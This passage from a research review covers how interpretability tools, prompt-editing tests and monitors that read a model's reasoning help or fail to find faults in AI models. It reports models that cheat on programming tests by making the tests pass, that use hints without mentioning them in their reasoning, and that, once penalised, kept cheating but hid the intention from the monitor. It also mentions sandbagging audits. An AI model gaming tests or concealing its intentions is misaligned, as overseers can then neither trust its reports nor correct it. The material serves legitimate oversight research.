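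The new numbers are also limited evidence. A preference for Italian food in a very small model may have little in common with deception in a large one, and Szablewski and colleagues altered only one stage of training in their realistic method. They recommend testing every tool on models trained in many different ways, with the strength of the behaviour matched across them.

### Faults that nobody planted

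Researchers can avoid the problem of unrealistic test models by studying behaviour that nobody intended. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and looks for surprising answers. An AI investigator then tries different edits to the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

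In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining some code and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The code named the function's two inputs "max" and "min", although the function could return numbers higher than "max". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers. The misleading names are a very partial explanation of the mistake, but they correctly predict when the model will make it.

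Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of such cases to test three tools that read a model's internal activity, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders. Another AI system saw a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved these predictions for either of the two target models, or for predictors from any of three companies, even after the researchers put considerable effort into making the tools more useful.

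The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour in question, but almost never that the first caused the second. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit made a difference. The predictor had to guess the connection, much as readers of saliency maps do.

The test put the tools at a disadvantage in some ways. The predictor could already read the whole conversation, which often revealed the answer, and the researchers excluded methods that alter a model's activity because those come close to running the experiment itself. A tool that fails this test might still help find a hidden aim. For ordinary mistakes, though, editing the prompt worked much better than looking inside the model. Editing the prompt is the same kind of test as moving the coin in CoinRun, and a full investigation cost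 only a dollar or two.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is a partial explanation that an overseer can read without special tools, but it may leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers usually check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark suggesting that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C when the hint is there, the hint caused the change, and faithful reasoning should include it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in only about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so these rates may not apply to current systems. But Karvonen and colleagues still found many behaviours in reasoning models whose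 cause was hard to predict from the written reasoning, and some cases where the reasoning was unfaithful.

Written reasoning is more useful for finding faults when a model has to work out how to misbehave. In 2025, OpenAI researchers studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A monitoring model that read the reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. A plan to rig a test takes several steps, which the model often wrote down, whereas a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning.

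This advantage depends on how developers train the model. When the OpenAI researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it cheated less at first. With more training, it continued to cheat but stopped revealing this in its reasoning. The penalty applied to what the monitor could see, so the model could avoid it either by behaving honestly or by leaving the intention out of its reasoning. A developer who rewards harmless-looking reasoning may therefore lose evidence of cheating that the reasoning would otherwise have provided.

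Training can also reward models for admitting what influenced them. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They had more success training models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. This skill carried over to new kinds of prompt and to planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

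### Which tasks explanations have helped with

Partial explanations have helped most with comparing agents and diagnosing particular faults. Well-chosen clips made people better at picking the stronger Pacman agent, and generated images helped them say what was wrong with the Space Invaders agent. In audits, access to a model's internals and training data helped teams find a planted aim, and reading a model's written reasoning helped a monitor catch cheating. Explanations have helped much less with predicting what an agent will do next or how it will respond to a change. They have often made no difference to these predictions and sometimes made them worse.

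There is less evidence on whether explanations help repair agents. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, cite a 2025 method that diagnosed and corrected a simulated driving agent, raising its reward by up to 273% without retraining it. Nobody has yet compared explanation methods on this task, so they plan to give an AI programmer a series of broken agents and one method at a time. One agent will have a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high, and another will have learned to give too little weight to distant rewards. They will score each method by how well the agents perform after the repair, using a programmer with no explanation method as the baseline. They have published the design but no results.

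Most of the successes also came in tests where people knew there was something to find. Participants in the Space Invaders study had to choose which of two agents was faulty, and every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so an investigator who assumed there was one was always right. An overseer approving an agent doesn't know whether it has a fault, and needs to know how often a search that finds nothing has missed a fault. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* came closer to this situation, but was too small to measure that rate. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it is still unclear whether current methods of studying a network's internals are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.
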